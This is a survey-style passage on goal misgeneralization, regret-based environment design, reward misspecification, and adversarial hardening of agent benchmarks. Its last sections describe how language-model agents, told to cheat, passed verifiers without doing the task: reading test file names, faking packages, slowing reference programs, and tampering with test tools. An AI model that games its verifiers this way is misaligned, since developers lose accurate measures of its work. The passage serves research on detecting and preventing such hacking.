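ACCEL can also produce more distinguishing mazes by editing copies of the ones it finds. In the main experiments, it made 12 random edits to each maze it copied, changing the walls or the mouse's starting point but never the position of the cheese, so an edited copy of a distinguishing maze was nearly always distinguishing too.

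At the lowest share, ACCEL's generator would have supplied only about 16 mazes with moved cheese in the whole corner run. All the others in its buffer must have descended from those, with the cheese in the same 16 or so places. Yet the mice trained with exact regret learned to find cheese across most of the grid. Training on a few cheese positions was apparently enough, as long as mazes with those positions made up enough of the training.

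Amplification weakened as distinguishing mazes became rarer. When their share was 0, ACCEL could not produce a maze that revealed the proxy, however much it rearranged the walls.

### Where regret-based training failed

In the keys mazes, ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than domain randomization, and its adversary failed to raise the share of distinguishing mazes above the underlying rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the regret estimate was the cause. The distinguishing mazes have only three chests, so a mouse is unlikely to do well in them by luck, and sampled regret is too low. Lucky runs are more common in mazes with ten chests, so those mazes can appear to offer more room for improvement.

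Editing then made the problem worse, because ACCEL filled its buffer with variations of the wrong mazes. Replay with sampled regret had the same bias but was affected less. With exact regret, ACCEL was the most robust method in the same environment, so editing helped or hurt depending on the score that guided it.

The failure of sampled regret in the key-and-chest mazes matters in practice because few real tasks have a solver. Sampled regret worked much better in the corner mazes, probably because a mouse early in training often reaches the cheese by accident on a small grid. It is much less likely to find a key and then a chest by accident three times.

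Another weakness appeared even where average scores were good. In the corner environment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained mouse from each configuration in 122 mazes that differed only in the cheese's position. Mice trained with better adversaries or more distinguishing mazes found the cheese in more places, but some still had blind spots, positions where they reliably did badly.

A blind spot is easy to miss in an average score. If a mouse failed at 5 of the 122 positions and succeeded everywhere else, its average would fall by only about 4%. Mice with blind spots hadn't reached minimax regret, however good their averages. The maps came from one training run per configuration, so they can't show how common blind spots are.

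### What the edits can change

Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately prevented ACCEL's edits from moving the cheese. Edits that moved it could have created distinguishing mazes freely, and the restriction kept those mazes as rare as the experiment required. They then tried three other sets of edits.

In one version, the last of the 12 edits always redrew the cheese's position from the training distribution. At a share of 1%, this put the cheese back in the corner 99% of the time. Editing a useful maze therefore nearly always removed what made it useful, and this version did worse than the original. In a second version, each edit had a one-in-twelve chance of being such a reset, so about 35% of edited mazes had no reset. Its results fell between those of the original and the first version, though with sampled regret it did as badly as the original in the keys mazes.

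The third version always ended by moving the cheese to a random cell, regardless of the training distribution. With both exact and sampled regret, it filled the buffer with distinguishing mazes even when the generator never produced one, so ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralization.

This is the most hopeful result for a designer whose training data contain no separating cases, but it depends on having the right edit available. Moving the cheese is an obvious edit that a designer might include without suspecting that the mouse would seek the corner. In the keys environment, the corresponding edit chose with equal probability between three keys with ten chests and ten keys with three chests. Few designers would write that edit unless they already suspected that the mouse might come to value keys.

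### Moving the cheese only a little

A designer may have some varied training levels but not the full variety found in deployment. To simulate this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese in the corner environment's distinguishing mazes to a square around the corner. They varied the square's size from a single cell to the whole grid. In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere.

Domain randomization scored badly at every size. The regret-based adversaries found the near-corner mazes and trained on them more often, and in some cases the mice then found cheese across the whole grid. This could work because regret doesn't depend on how far the cheese is from the corner. If the cheese is two cells away and the mouse stops in the corner, the mouse loses nearly the full point, even though the maze looks almost the same as an ordinary one. The success was only partial, because learning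 not to stop in the corner doesn't guarantee that a mouse will cross the maze for cheese on the far side.

### Training for longer

Regret-based methods use extra steps for scoring, so domain randomization might catch up if it were trained for longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the dish environment, where domain randomization had done best. They extended its training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million, far more than the regret-based methods had used for scoring and updates combined.

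At a share of 0.1%, the mice gradually stopped going to the dish. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less, and even 1,500 million steps didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. These experiments used three training runs per configuration.

The number of distinguishing mazes may matter as well as their share. By a rough count, a run of 1,500 million steps includes about 11,700 of them at 0.1%, close to the 15,600 in a shorter run at 1%, and domain randomization succeeded in both. At 0.01%, the longer run includes only about 1,170. If domain randomization needs several thousand such mazes, a designer could in principle keep training until enough turned up, but training would take ten times as long each time the mazes became ten times rarer. An adversary that stores and copies the ones it finds avoids most of that wait.

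### Making the dish easier to notice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of grids showing the dish, since using six was a design choice. With only one such grid, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even when distinguishing mazes were rare. With more grids, domain randomization became much more likely to produce mice that went to the dish, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before.

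The adversaries' choices hardly changed as the number of grids rose. This makes sense, since a mouse that goes to the wrong object has high regret regardless of what attracted it there. The experiment also shows that the 1% threshold for domain randomization in the dish environment depends partly on how the experimenters displayed the maze.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a related effect without an adversary. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then had them choose between pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, and a cross was the most influential shape. How easily a network learns a feature seems to affect which goal it learns, even if the training reward doesn't favour one feature over another.

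Brown and Young trained some of their agents in a second stage with a new goal object. These agents often kept their preferences from the first stage, and when the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new object's other feature. A proxy might therefore be harder to remove if the adversary finds it late, after the mouse has spent a long time going to the corner. But in Brown and Young's main comparison, nothing in the second stage penalized the earlier preference, whereas an adversary that keeps moving the cheese would penalize the mouse every time it went to the corner.

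### Small grids and inferred goals

Even the most robust method was tested in a setting that was easy in some respects. The mazes contain only walls, a mouse and one or two kinds of object, so few features could serve as proxies. The mouse sees the whole maze, so there is no irreducible regret. The reward is correct in every maze, including the rare ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues planted one known proxy in each environment, and their measurements of amplification depend on knowing which mazes expose it. The experiments therefore can't show how regret-based training would handle a rich environment where the learner could adopt any of hundreds of proxies.

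They also inferred the mice's goals from behaviour. A mouse that reliably reaches the top-left corner might have learned to seek it, or might have a general tendency to go up and left. Either mouse would score well on the proxy, and the tests were not designed to tell them apart. The difference would matter in a larger maze or one where the corner was somewhere else.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of behaviour in a single training run. The agent also looked for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed consistently for the top-left region, collecting the cheese on the way where possible, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese.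 Regret fell sharply at each transition, while a measure of the policy's complexity rose.

The agent therefore passed through a stage of going to the corner even when most episodes penalized it. Elliott and colleagues argue that training tends to move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. If so, a mouse could stay in the corner-seeking stage when distinguishing mazes are rare, because moving on would barely reduce its average regret. An adversary that made those mazes common would increase the benefit of moving on. But Elliott and colleagues measured average regret over a fixed distribution, so their experiment doesn't test an adversary directly.

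The corner results are also limited by the number of training runs, which was eight per configuration. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which began as an attempt to reproduce one of Langosco and colleagues' maze results, found that roughly one agent in 500 learned to solve a task in an unusual way. At that rate, eight runs would have less than a 2% chance of including such an agent. The averages may describe typical mice well but give little information about the occasional mouse that learns something unusual.

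There is also no agreed score below which a mouse counts as having misgeneralized. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues' definition requires a low reward without specifying how low. The 1% and 10% thresholds therefore come from judging where a curve of average scores starts to drop, and someone with a stricter standard could set them higher.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the regret-based results by late 2026. All three maze environments are available in *jaxgmg*, a public software library that its developers describe as unfinished research code. Its built-in training program supports only the corner maze so far, so rechecking ACCEL's failure with keys and chests would require additional code.

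## When the reward function itself is the proxy

In the maze experiments with planted proxies, a search for high regret could expose a corner-seeking mouse because the reward was correct. If the designer writes the wrong reward, the same search can miss the levels where the robot does the most harm.

### No regret in the lava

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The written reward gives 10 points for reaching the target and takes off 1 point per step, plus 1 more for each step on grass. The designer hasn't thought about lava, so the written reward takes off 1 point for a step on lava, the same as for a step on dirt. The intended reward would also take off 50 points for driving into lava, because lava badly damages the robot.

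In one level, the direct route to the target takes 4 steps and crosses a stream of lava. A dirt path around the lava takes 8. These numbers are invented, and rewards are not discounted.

| Route | Measured return | Intended return | Measured regret | Intended regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 6 | −44 | 0 | 46 |
| Around it on dirt | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The robot that drives into the lava has the best possible measured return, so its measured regret is 0. It would still be 0 if the lava reduced the intended return by 5,000 points instead of 50. More generally, a policy that is optimal for the written reward in every level has a measured regret of 0 by definition, whatever its intended return.

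The search can even make a well-behaved robot worse. A robot that goes around the lava has a measured regret of 4, so an adversary would tend to store this level and keep training the robot on it until the robot learned to drive across the lava.

None of the level-scoring methods covered so far avoids this problem. PAIRED's antagonist is trained on the same written reward as the protagonist. Sampled regret, the value-based scores and learnability also depend on that reward, and a solver would only give a regret of exactly 0. A lava level might enter the buffer for another reason, such as the robot still driving badly, and a person inspecting the buffer might then notice the damage. But the level's high score wouldn't indicate a fault in the reward.

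The search therefore needs a second source of judgement, usually a person. Designers can often recognize a bad outcome that they didn't think of when writing the reward. But they can't watch the robot in hundreds of thousands of levels, so they need some way to choose which ones to watch.

### The written reward as evidence

The lava example comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it. This evidence is reliable only for the kinds of environment the designer had in mind.

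They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Let w̃ be the written reward, w* the true reward and M̃ the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃)

The constant β is higher for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then reverses the formula to give a probability for each possible true reward.

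For example, suppose the designer tested the robot only in a level with a 6-step dirt path and a 4-step shortcut over grass. Under the written reward, the dirt path is worth 4 and the shortcut 2. The true reward is either the written one, the same reward with a lava penalty, or one that penalizes dirt instead of grass. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the designer could have written either a reward that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it over the grass.

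Under each of the first two candidates, the probability that the designer writes the dirt-path reward is e^4 / (e^4 + e^2), or about 0.88. The lava penalty makes no difference because the level has no lava. Under the third candidate, the dirt path is worth −2 and the grass 6, so the probability is about 0.0003. If all three were equally likely at first, the first two now have a probability of almost 50% each and the third about 0.02%. The robot can nearly rule out the candidate that favors grass, but it has learned nothing about the lava penalty.

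The agent can then plan cautiously by choosing the route with the best worst-case return over the plausible reward functions. In the lava level, the worst-case return is −44 for driving across the lava and 2 for going around it, so the agent goes around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested robots in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred possible rewards and planned cautiously over them drove into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain in training, but in testing one of them read lava as the target. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious one went to the target that both sensors recognized.

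In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava if the designer's reward was a simple function of those numbers. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Their method fails if the true reward isn't close to any of the candidates, and it assumes that the designer's mistakes aren't systematically biased. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to fixing misspecified rewards.

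### Choosing what to show the designer

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, turned this into a search over environments. Designers already revise their rewards when they come across a failure, sometimes only after deployment. The method tries to bring those failures forward by choosing which environment the designer sees next. One round works like this:

1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments seen so far.
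2. The program updates its belief about the true reward, using almost the same model of the designer as inverse reward design.
3. It picks the environment where the designer's next answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty the most.
4. The designer sees how the robot behaves there and revises the reward.

The model of the designer adds up the true reward over all the environments M₁ to M_n that the designer is considering:

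P(w̃ | w*, M₁…M_n) ∝ exp(β × Σ_i true reward of the best behaviour for w̃ in M_i)

The designer can revise the reward to work in every environment so far, or write a separate one for the new environment alone. Earlier research found the second option easier for designers. The program uses 500 sample rewards to represent a probability distribution over possible rewards. After each response from the designer, it weights the samples by how well they explain what the designer wrote, then draws a new set using those weights.

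To choose the next environment M, it calculates the expected information gain:

gain(M) = current uncertainty about w* − expected uncertainty after the designer's answer in M

The uncertainty here is entropy, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the written reward and the one with a lava penalty. Another level without lava has a gain of 0, because the designer would give the same answers in either case. In the lava level, a designer who doesn't mind lava will probably keep the reward, and one who does will almost certainly change it. With β at 1 and the same choice between two rewards, the gain is about 0.93 bits. The robot that drives across still has a measured regret of 0, but this level is now an excellent one to show the designer.

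The program looks only one question ahead and simplifies the calculation by assuming the designer's next answer will be exactly the true reward. Even so, comparing 500 rewards in 64 randomly chosen environments requires up to 32,000 plans, and each proposal took about 4 minutes.

The designer can also add a feature to the reward, such as one for lava. Without that feature, none of the candidate rewards can express a lava penalty, so the program can't represent uncertainty about one. When a feature is added, the program recomputes what every earlier answer implies about the larger set of rewards.

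### The driving experiments

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, with two other cars and two traffic cones in the way. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from the other cars. There were about 274,000 possible environments for development and 91,000 for deployment. The only difference was that the other cars started in a narrower band around the robot car in the deployment environments.

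They compared three ways of choosing the next environment: by information gain, at random, and by a difficulty score that was higher when cars and cones were closer. In the first experiment, a program simulated the designer by writing noisy versions of a known true reward. Over nine rounds, the rewards inferred from environments chosen by information gain had lower regret in deployment than those from either alternative, and also did better than the designer's latest reward. These differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05) whether the simulated designer revised one reward for all the environments or wrote a new one each time.

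The environments chosen for information also had the highest regret under the true reward, relative to the deployment average. Some looked easy. In one, there were only two other cars on the road, but the current reward made the robot car crash. Selecting environments by difficulty score tended to produce similar crowded scenes, many of which earlier revisions had already dealt with.

The second experiment involved 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own university. They spent 10 minutes learning the features, then did four rounds of design with each method. With three random seeds, this produced 36 reward designs. He and Dragan had no known true reward to compare these with, so they counted violations of seven rules, including rules against colliding, leaving the road and driving too fast. Rewards designed with the information-based method led to the fewest violations in deployment.

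The experts also rated the car's behaviour in the proposed environments on seven-point scales, and judged it worse in the environments chosen for information than in those chosen for difficulty. Some of the cases they rated most problematic, including several near-collisions, broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would have missed them.

Using simulated designers somewhat favours the method, because they behaved much as its model assumes, but with more noise. The study with experts is better evidence in this respect, but it was small. In both experiments, development and deployment had the same two cars, two cones and six features, so neither included anything as unfamiliar as lava. The experiments show that the method can find unexpected combinations of familiar things.

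He and Dragan note that their method has no formal guarantee of finding edge cases, and that choosing from random candidates is inefficient. The method also needs a supply of realistic environments. If deployment differs drastically from all of them, the robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated. The method must also compute a new plan for every candidate reward in every candidate environment, which is feasible for a simple simulated car but not if each plan requires training a policy by reinforcement learning.

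### Information or regret

A program can search millions of levels for regret because no person has to look at them. Searching for information takes a person's time on every level, but it can reveal that the reward is wrong.

A weakness of choosing levels by information is that it takes little account of the stakes. Suppose two equally likely reward functions rank two routes in opposite order, with a difference of 10 points in one level and 10,000 in another. A designer would notice either difference, so both levels provide nearly 1 bit of information about which reward function is right.

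Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring regret back in a form that allows for uncertainty about the reward. For each environment T, they find the policy that loses least on average over the rewards R that are still plausible. They then choose the environment where even this policy loses the most:

max over T of min over π of average over R of [best return under R in T − return of π under R in T]

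If the disagreement is worth 10 points, choosing either route loses 5 on average. If it is worth 10,000, the average loss is 5,000, so the second level gets a much higher score. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that searching for information can waste demonstrations on parts of the environment that no good policy would visit. Like ordinary regret, their score stays low in impossible levels.

In the lava level, the best compromise is to go around the lava. This loses 4 points if lava is harmless and nothing if it isn't, so the score is 2. The score is low because going around loses few points, but it is still higher than the robot's measured regret, which was 0.

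They also prove that if the score is 0 in every available environment, a robot that plans with the average of the plausible rewards behaves optimally in all of them. This helps only if the true reward is still among the plausible ones. If the program assigns all probability to the written reward, every environment scores 0. A search for information also scores every environment 0, because no environment can change that probability. Both methods can find the lava only if the program starts with some uncertainty about the lava's reward.

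### Learning the reward from demonstrations

The person can also demonstrate the task instead of revising a reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from someone's behaviour, but behaviour in one environment usually fits many different rewards. If a person always demonstrates in mazes with the cheese in the corner, their behaviour fits a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner equally well, however many demonstrations they give.

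Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much of this ambiguity a good choice of environments can remove. Their demonstrator always behaves optimally, and the reward depends only on which state the demonstrator reaches. They prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment exactly when one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other:

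R′ = αR + c, with α > 0

Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless because it never changes what the robot should do. The only other exception is a constant reward, which makes every behaviour optimal, so no demonstration can rule it out. For any other pair of rewards, some environment can separate the two.

If the experimenter can decide where every action leads, very few environments are needed to estimate the demonstrator's reward for each state. The first environments offer choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst ones. Later environments offer a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the demonstrator prefers the state to a 50% chance of the best, the next environment offers a 75% chance, and so on. One environment can test many states at once,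 so the number needed grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 are enough: 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles.

Few experimenters have that much control. When only a limited set of environments is available, Amin and Singh suggest always choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They prove that the number of environments this requires is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible strategy. They ran experiments in 10-by-10 mazes where they could move only the walls. One state had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. After 25 mazes, the largest error in the inferred reward was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The best result from a single maze was an error above 5. These figures assume that the experimenter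 sees what the demonstrator would do in every state.

Letting the person interact with the robot doesn't remove the ambiguity if both stay in one environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes this point about an earlier proposal in which a person actively helps a robot learn the reward.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their own score in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. The program moved the obstacles and received two demonstrations in each new layout. After three layouts, it had located all three goals and the lava strips. With a fixed layout, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the other two remained undiscovered. Random layouts also left some goals undiscovered, partly because some layouts were unsolvable.

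Their other tests were less clear-cut. They inferred rewards from 50 demonstrations, trained new policies on those rewards and tested them in unfamiliar versions of each task. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with continuous movement | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
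| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments carefully helped in the maze and swimmer tasks. In the other two tasks, randomly varied environments did about as well, with differences within the margin of error. The swimmer result is also less convincing as a success, because policies that directly copied the expert scored 110 or more without inferring a reward.

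### An adversary that varies the reward

An adversary can also search over reward functions while the environment stays fixed. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start with a proxy reward and a *reference policy* whose behaviour is known. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r in the situations the reference policy encounters. Among the rewards that satisfy this condition, the adversary picks the worst one for the learner, and the learner maximizes its return under that reward.

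The adversary's best choice can be calculated directly, which gives a lower bound on how much the learner improves on the reference policy. With both rewards rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy:

true improvement ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the learner's average written reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. If r is 0.6, P is 1 and χ² is 2, the bound is 0.6 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the learner may be worse than the reference policy. If the learner earns the same written reward with a χ² of 1.25, the bound is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it must be better than the reference policy.

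The bound applies only if the learner stays within situations that the reference policy sometimes meets. Outside them, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. The learner should therefore avoid lava if the reference policy has never touched it, but it should also avoid unfamiliar things that might be valuable. In practice, a neural network has to estimate how unfamiliar each situation is, and Liu and colleagues suspect that theirs sometimes missed rare situations.

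Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and training a language model on a learned reward. It had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalizes moving away from the reference policy but relies on a single written reward, and its true returns were competitive. The method optimizes worst-case return, so the first result is less surprising than it may sound. Choosing r is also a problem, because nobody knows the true correlation in advance. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for controlling blood glucose.

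Training against this adversary requires no human input, but it doesn't identify the true reward. It makes the learner cautious about every reward that fits the assumed correlation, whereas a well-chosen environment can rule some of those rewards out. The two approaches could be combined. In one version of the adversarial method, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the adversary's weights show which features the policy is most vulnerable to. Liu and colleagues suggest using these weights to guide further questions to people. That version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features it didn't include.

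### When the judge sees only the measurement

The methods that consult a person assume that the person can see what actually happened. Suppose the designer checks the robot's route on a map drawn by a terrain classifier that labels lava as dirt. The robot drives across the lava, the map shows a short dirt path, and the designer approves.

The approval contains no information about lava, because the designer would have approved whether or not lava mattered to them. But the program models the designer as having judged the real outcome, so it treats the approval as strong evidence that lava is harmless. In the earlier example, the probability it assigns to the written reward would rise from 50% to almost 100%. It would then stop proposing lava levels, because it would have almost no uncertainty left to resolve.

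Adding more judges doesn't help if they all rely on the same inaccurate map. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives a reward less weight where human ratings vary or the learner's own value estimates disagree. In tests with simulated raters, this greatly reduced reward hacking. But the method assumes that large errors in the reward come with large disagreement. If the map shows dirt where there is lava, the raters and the value networks trained on their ratings can all agree on a high score for driving into the lava.

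Changing the level can't fix this if the judges see only the map. Someone has to check the outcome without relying on the classifier, for example by inspecting the robot after the run.

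## Adversarial search for flawed tasks in language-model training and testing

Developers train and test language-model agents on tasks such as fixing a program or configuring a server. Each task has an instruction, a working environment with files and tools, and a *verifier*, a program that determines whether an attempt earns reward, usually by running tests after the agent finishes. Passing the verifier is only a proxy for doing the job, so an attempt with a bad outcome can still earn reward.

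*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a script to diagnose failing disks from their technical data. The names of the test files indicated which disks were healthy, so one agent wrote a script that read only the names, and it passed. The file name is a proxy here, like the corner in the cheese mazes. A test file with a misleading name would distinguish this script from one that uses the technical data.

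The adversary searches for attempts that pass the verifier without doing the job. In the mazes, the remedy was to train the mouse on the levels that exposed its failure. Here the usual remedy is to repair the verifier, because an agent trained with a faulty one earns reward for the shortcut.

### How many tasks allow cheating

Zhong and colleagues gave 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They told the models to pass each task without solving it and didn't show them the verifier's code. The models passed 4,848 times. Another language model judged 75% of these passes to be cheating. The cheating passes came from 323 tasks, or 16% of the total.

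The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms. That check doesn't cover exploits that the judge misclassified as honest work, so the true number could be higher. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used collection, the count rises from 13 to 47 of the 89 tasks. Both papers report the same 3,632 cheating attempts, so the difference probably comes from how they counted tasks that appear in more than one collection.

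Because the models were told to cheat, these figures show how many tasks allow cheating but not how often an agent would cheat unprompted. Many tasks also had more than one flaw. In a task that required a virtual display, agents faked the software packages, the running program or the tool that reports the display's settings, so blocking one of these exploits would have left the other two.

### Hacker, fixer and solver

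Zhong and colleagues therefore repeat the search after every repair. Three language-model agents take turns:

1. The *hacker* gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task. Later attempts can draw on summaries of earlier failures.
2. The *fixer* studies a successful exploit and edits the verifier or the working environment to block it.
3. The *solver* attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the program keeps the edit. Otherwise, it discards the edit and the fixer tries again.

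The loop stops when the hacker fails all three attempts in a round, or after ten rounds of attack and repair.

The loop finds more exploits when the hacker can read the verifier's code for most of the rounds and when fixers working on different tasks can share general repairs through a common pool. Reading the code helped on KernelBench, a collection of tasks that ask for fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs). The score is a reference program's running time divided by the agent's, so an agent can raise it by slowing the reference program down. Hackers that could read the code found this exploit twice on one task, and one of them got a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found it.

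Without a solver, a fixer could block every exploit by rejecting every submission. Something close to this happened on KernelBench, where Zhong and colleagues saved effort by checking each repair against one fixed reference solution instead of a solver that writes new ones. The reference solution didn't use the standard method of submitting custom GPU code, so it kept passing after the fixer had blocked that method. The final verifier rejected every honest solution in the test set. In an earlier round, one fixer had found the problem and narrowed the block, but later updates from the shared pool brought the problem back.

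To correct this, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The final verifier then accepted 98% of honest solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% from Claude Opus 4.7, and it still blocked every test attack. But when they corrected the round 5 verifier in the same way, the success rate of Gemini's unaided attacks rose from 0% to 61%, because that verifier had blocked them largely by rejecting nearly everything. A low attack success rate is therefore little evidence that a verifier works unless it also accepts honest solutions.

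### Two benchmarks, two results

The hacker and fixer ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger models then attacked the repaired verifiers without seeing their code. Zhong and colleagues call this *weak-to-strong* hardening. In one test, the attacker received a description of a published exploit and had to make it work, while in the other it had to find an exploit itself.

| Test | KernelBench (one task) | Terminal Bench (77 tasks) |
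|---|---|---|
| Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Unaided attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Unaided attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% → 0% | not tested |
| Honest solutions accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 98% after the correction | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from a single matrix-multiplication task, because all 100 tasks in that set use the same verifier. They cover 133 attacks based on 15 published exploits, and 49 unaided attacks by each model. The researchers collected the attacks once and scored them against each version of the verifier. This is reasonable for attackers that get no feedback, but it doesn't test an attacker that can probe the repaired verifier and adapt. Even for attackers without feedback, zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

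On Terminal Bench, at least one of eight known exploits still worked on 92% of the repaired tasks. Some repairs also rejected legitimate solutions. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check on intermediate calculations, which also rejected solutions that had validly changed the method.

The most likely reason for the gap is that KernelBench has one verifier to repair and Terminal Bench has many. On KernelBench, fixers working on 45 tasks contributed to the pool, and every line of the final verifier for the tested task came from work on other tasks. On Terminal Bench, a repair to one verifier often doesn't help with another. Zhong and colleagues attribute the noisier results there to the variety of tasks and exploits, but this is an inference, because no experiment isolates that cause.

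This explanation is probably incomplete as well. With sharing turned off on KernelBench, a hacker that could read the verifier still reduced Gemini's known exploits to 2% and its unaided attacks to 0%. Another difference is that all eight known Terminal Bench exploits tamper with tools that the tests rely on. They can do so because the tests run in the same environment where the agent worked, and repairing individual tests doesn't change that.

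When the Terminal Bench hacker couldn't read the verifier, shared repairs even made known exploits more successful. Their success rate rose from 43% to 51% after hardening, excluding solutions that a judge deemed honest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this hacker never tried such exploits, while the fixer added more for them to tamper with.

A few tasks can't have a reliable verifier in their present form. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

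### Moving the verifier out of reach

Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier into a separate environment that receives only a specified list of the agent's output files. The hacker and fixer then work for up to 15 rounds. Each repair must pass a review that checks whether it changes the task's meaning, accept a stored set of honest solutions, and let a fresh solver complete the task.

GPT-5.6-Luna did the hardening, and three stronger models attacked the results. The table shows the success rates for one of them, Claude Opus 5, over three attempts at each of 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

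| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Unaided attacks | Known exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Separate verifier | 94% | 30% | 18% | 96% |
| After the loop | 91% | 12% | 5% | 63% |

Separation alone stopped most of the known exploits, which supports the idea that the shared environment was a major weakness in the earlier experiment. But separation hardly affected an attacker that could read the code. Most of the progress against that attacker came from the loop, and the attacker still succeeded in 63% of attempts.

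The gap was wider on KernelBench, where, after hardening, Opus 5 never succeeded without the verifier's code but succeeded in 81% of attempts with it. The earlier study used different hardening, but this result is a reason not to treat its 0% as proof that no exploits remained. Neither test condition quite matches the position of an agent in training, which usually can't read the verifier but receives rewards over many attempts and could learn about the verifier from them.

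Repeated rounds of attack and repair found flaws that a single repair missed. In one KernelBench task, the hacker returned correct answers during the accuracy check and wrong ones that took little computation during the speed test. The fixer added accuracy checks to the speed test, so the hacker computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then supplied new inputs for every run. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each Terminal Bench task and made one repair with the same safeguards. With access to the code, Opus 5 then succeeded in 83% of its attempts to hack the tasks, compared with 63% after the full loop.

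Without the safeguards, honest success on Terminal Bench fell to 71%. In one case, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed a new one because the list of output files left out a file the new solution needed. The fixer added the file and kept the rest of the repair. The full process cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task in recorded model fees, so expense is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

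### An auditor for a learned reward

For tasks that are hard to check with tests, such as giving helpful advice, developers often train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. A fixer can't correct a reward model by editing a line of code. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train another network to recognize answers that exploit the reward model.

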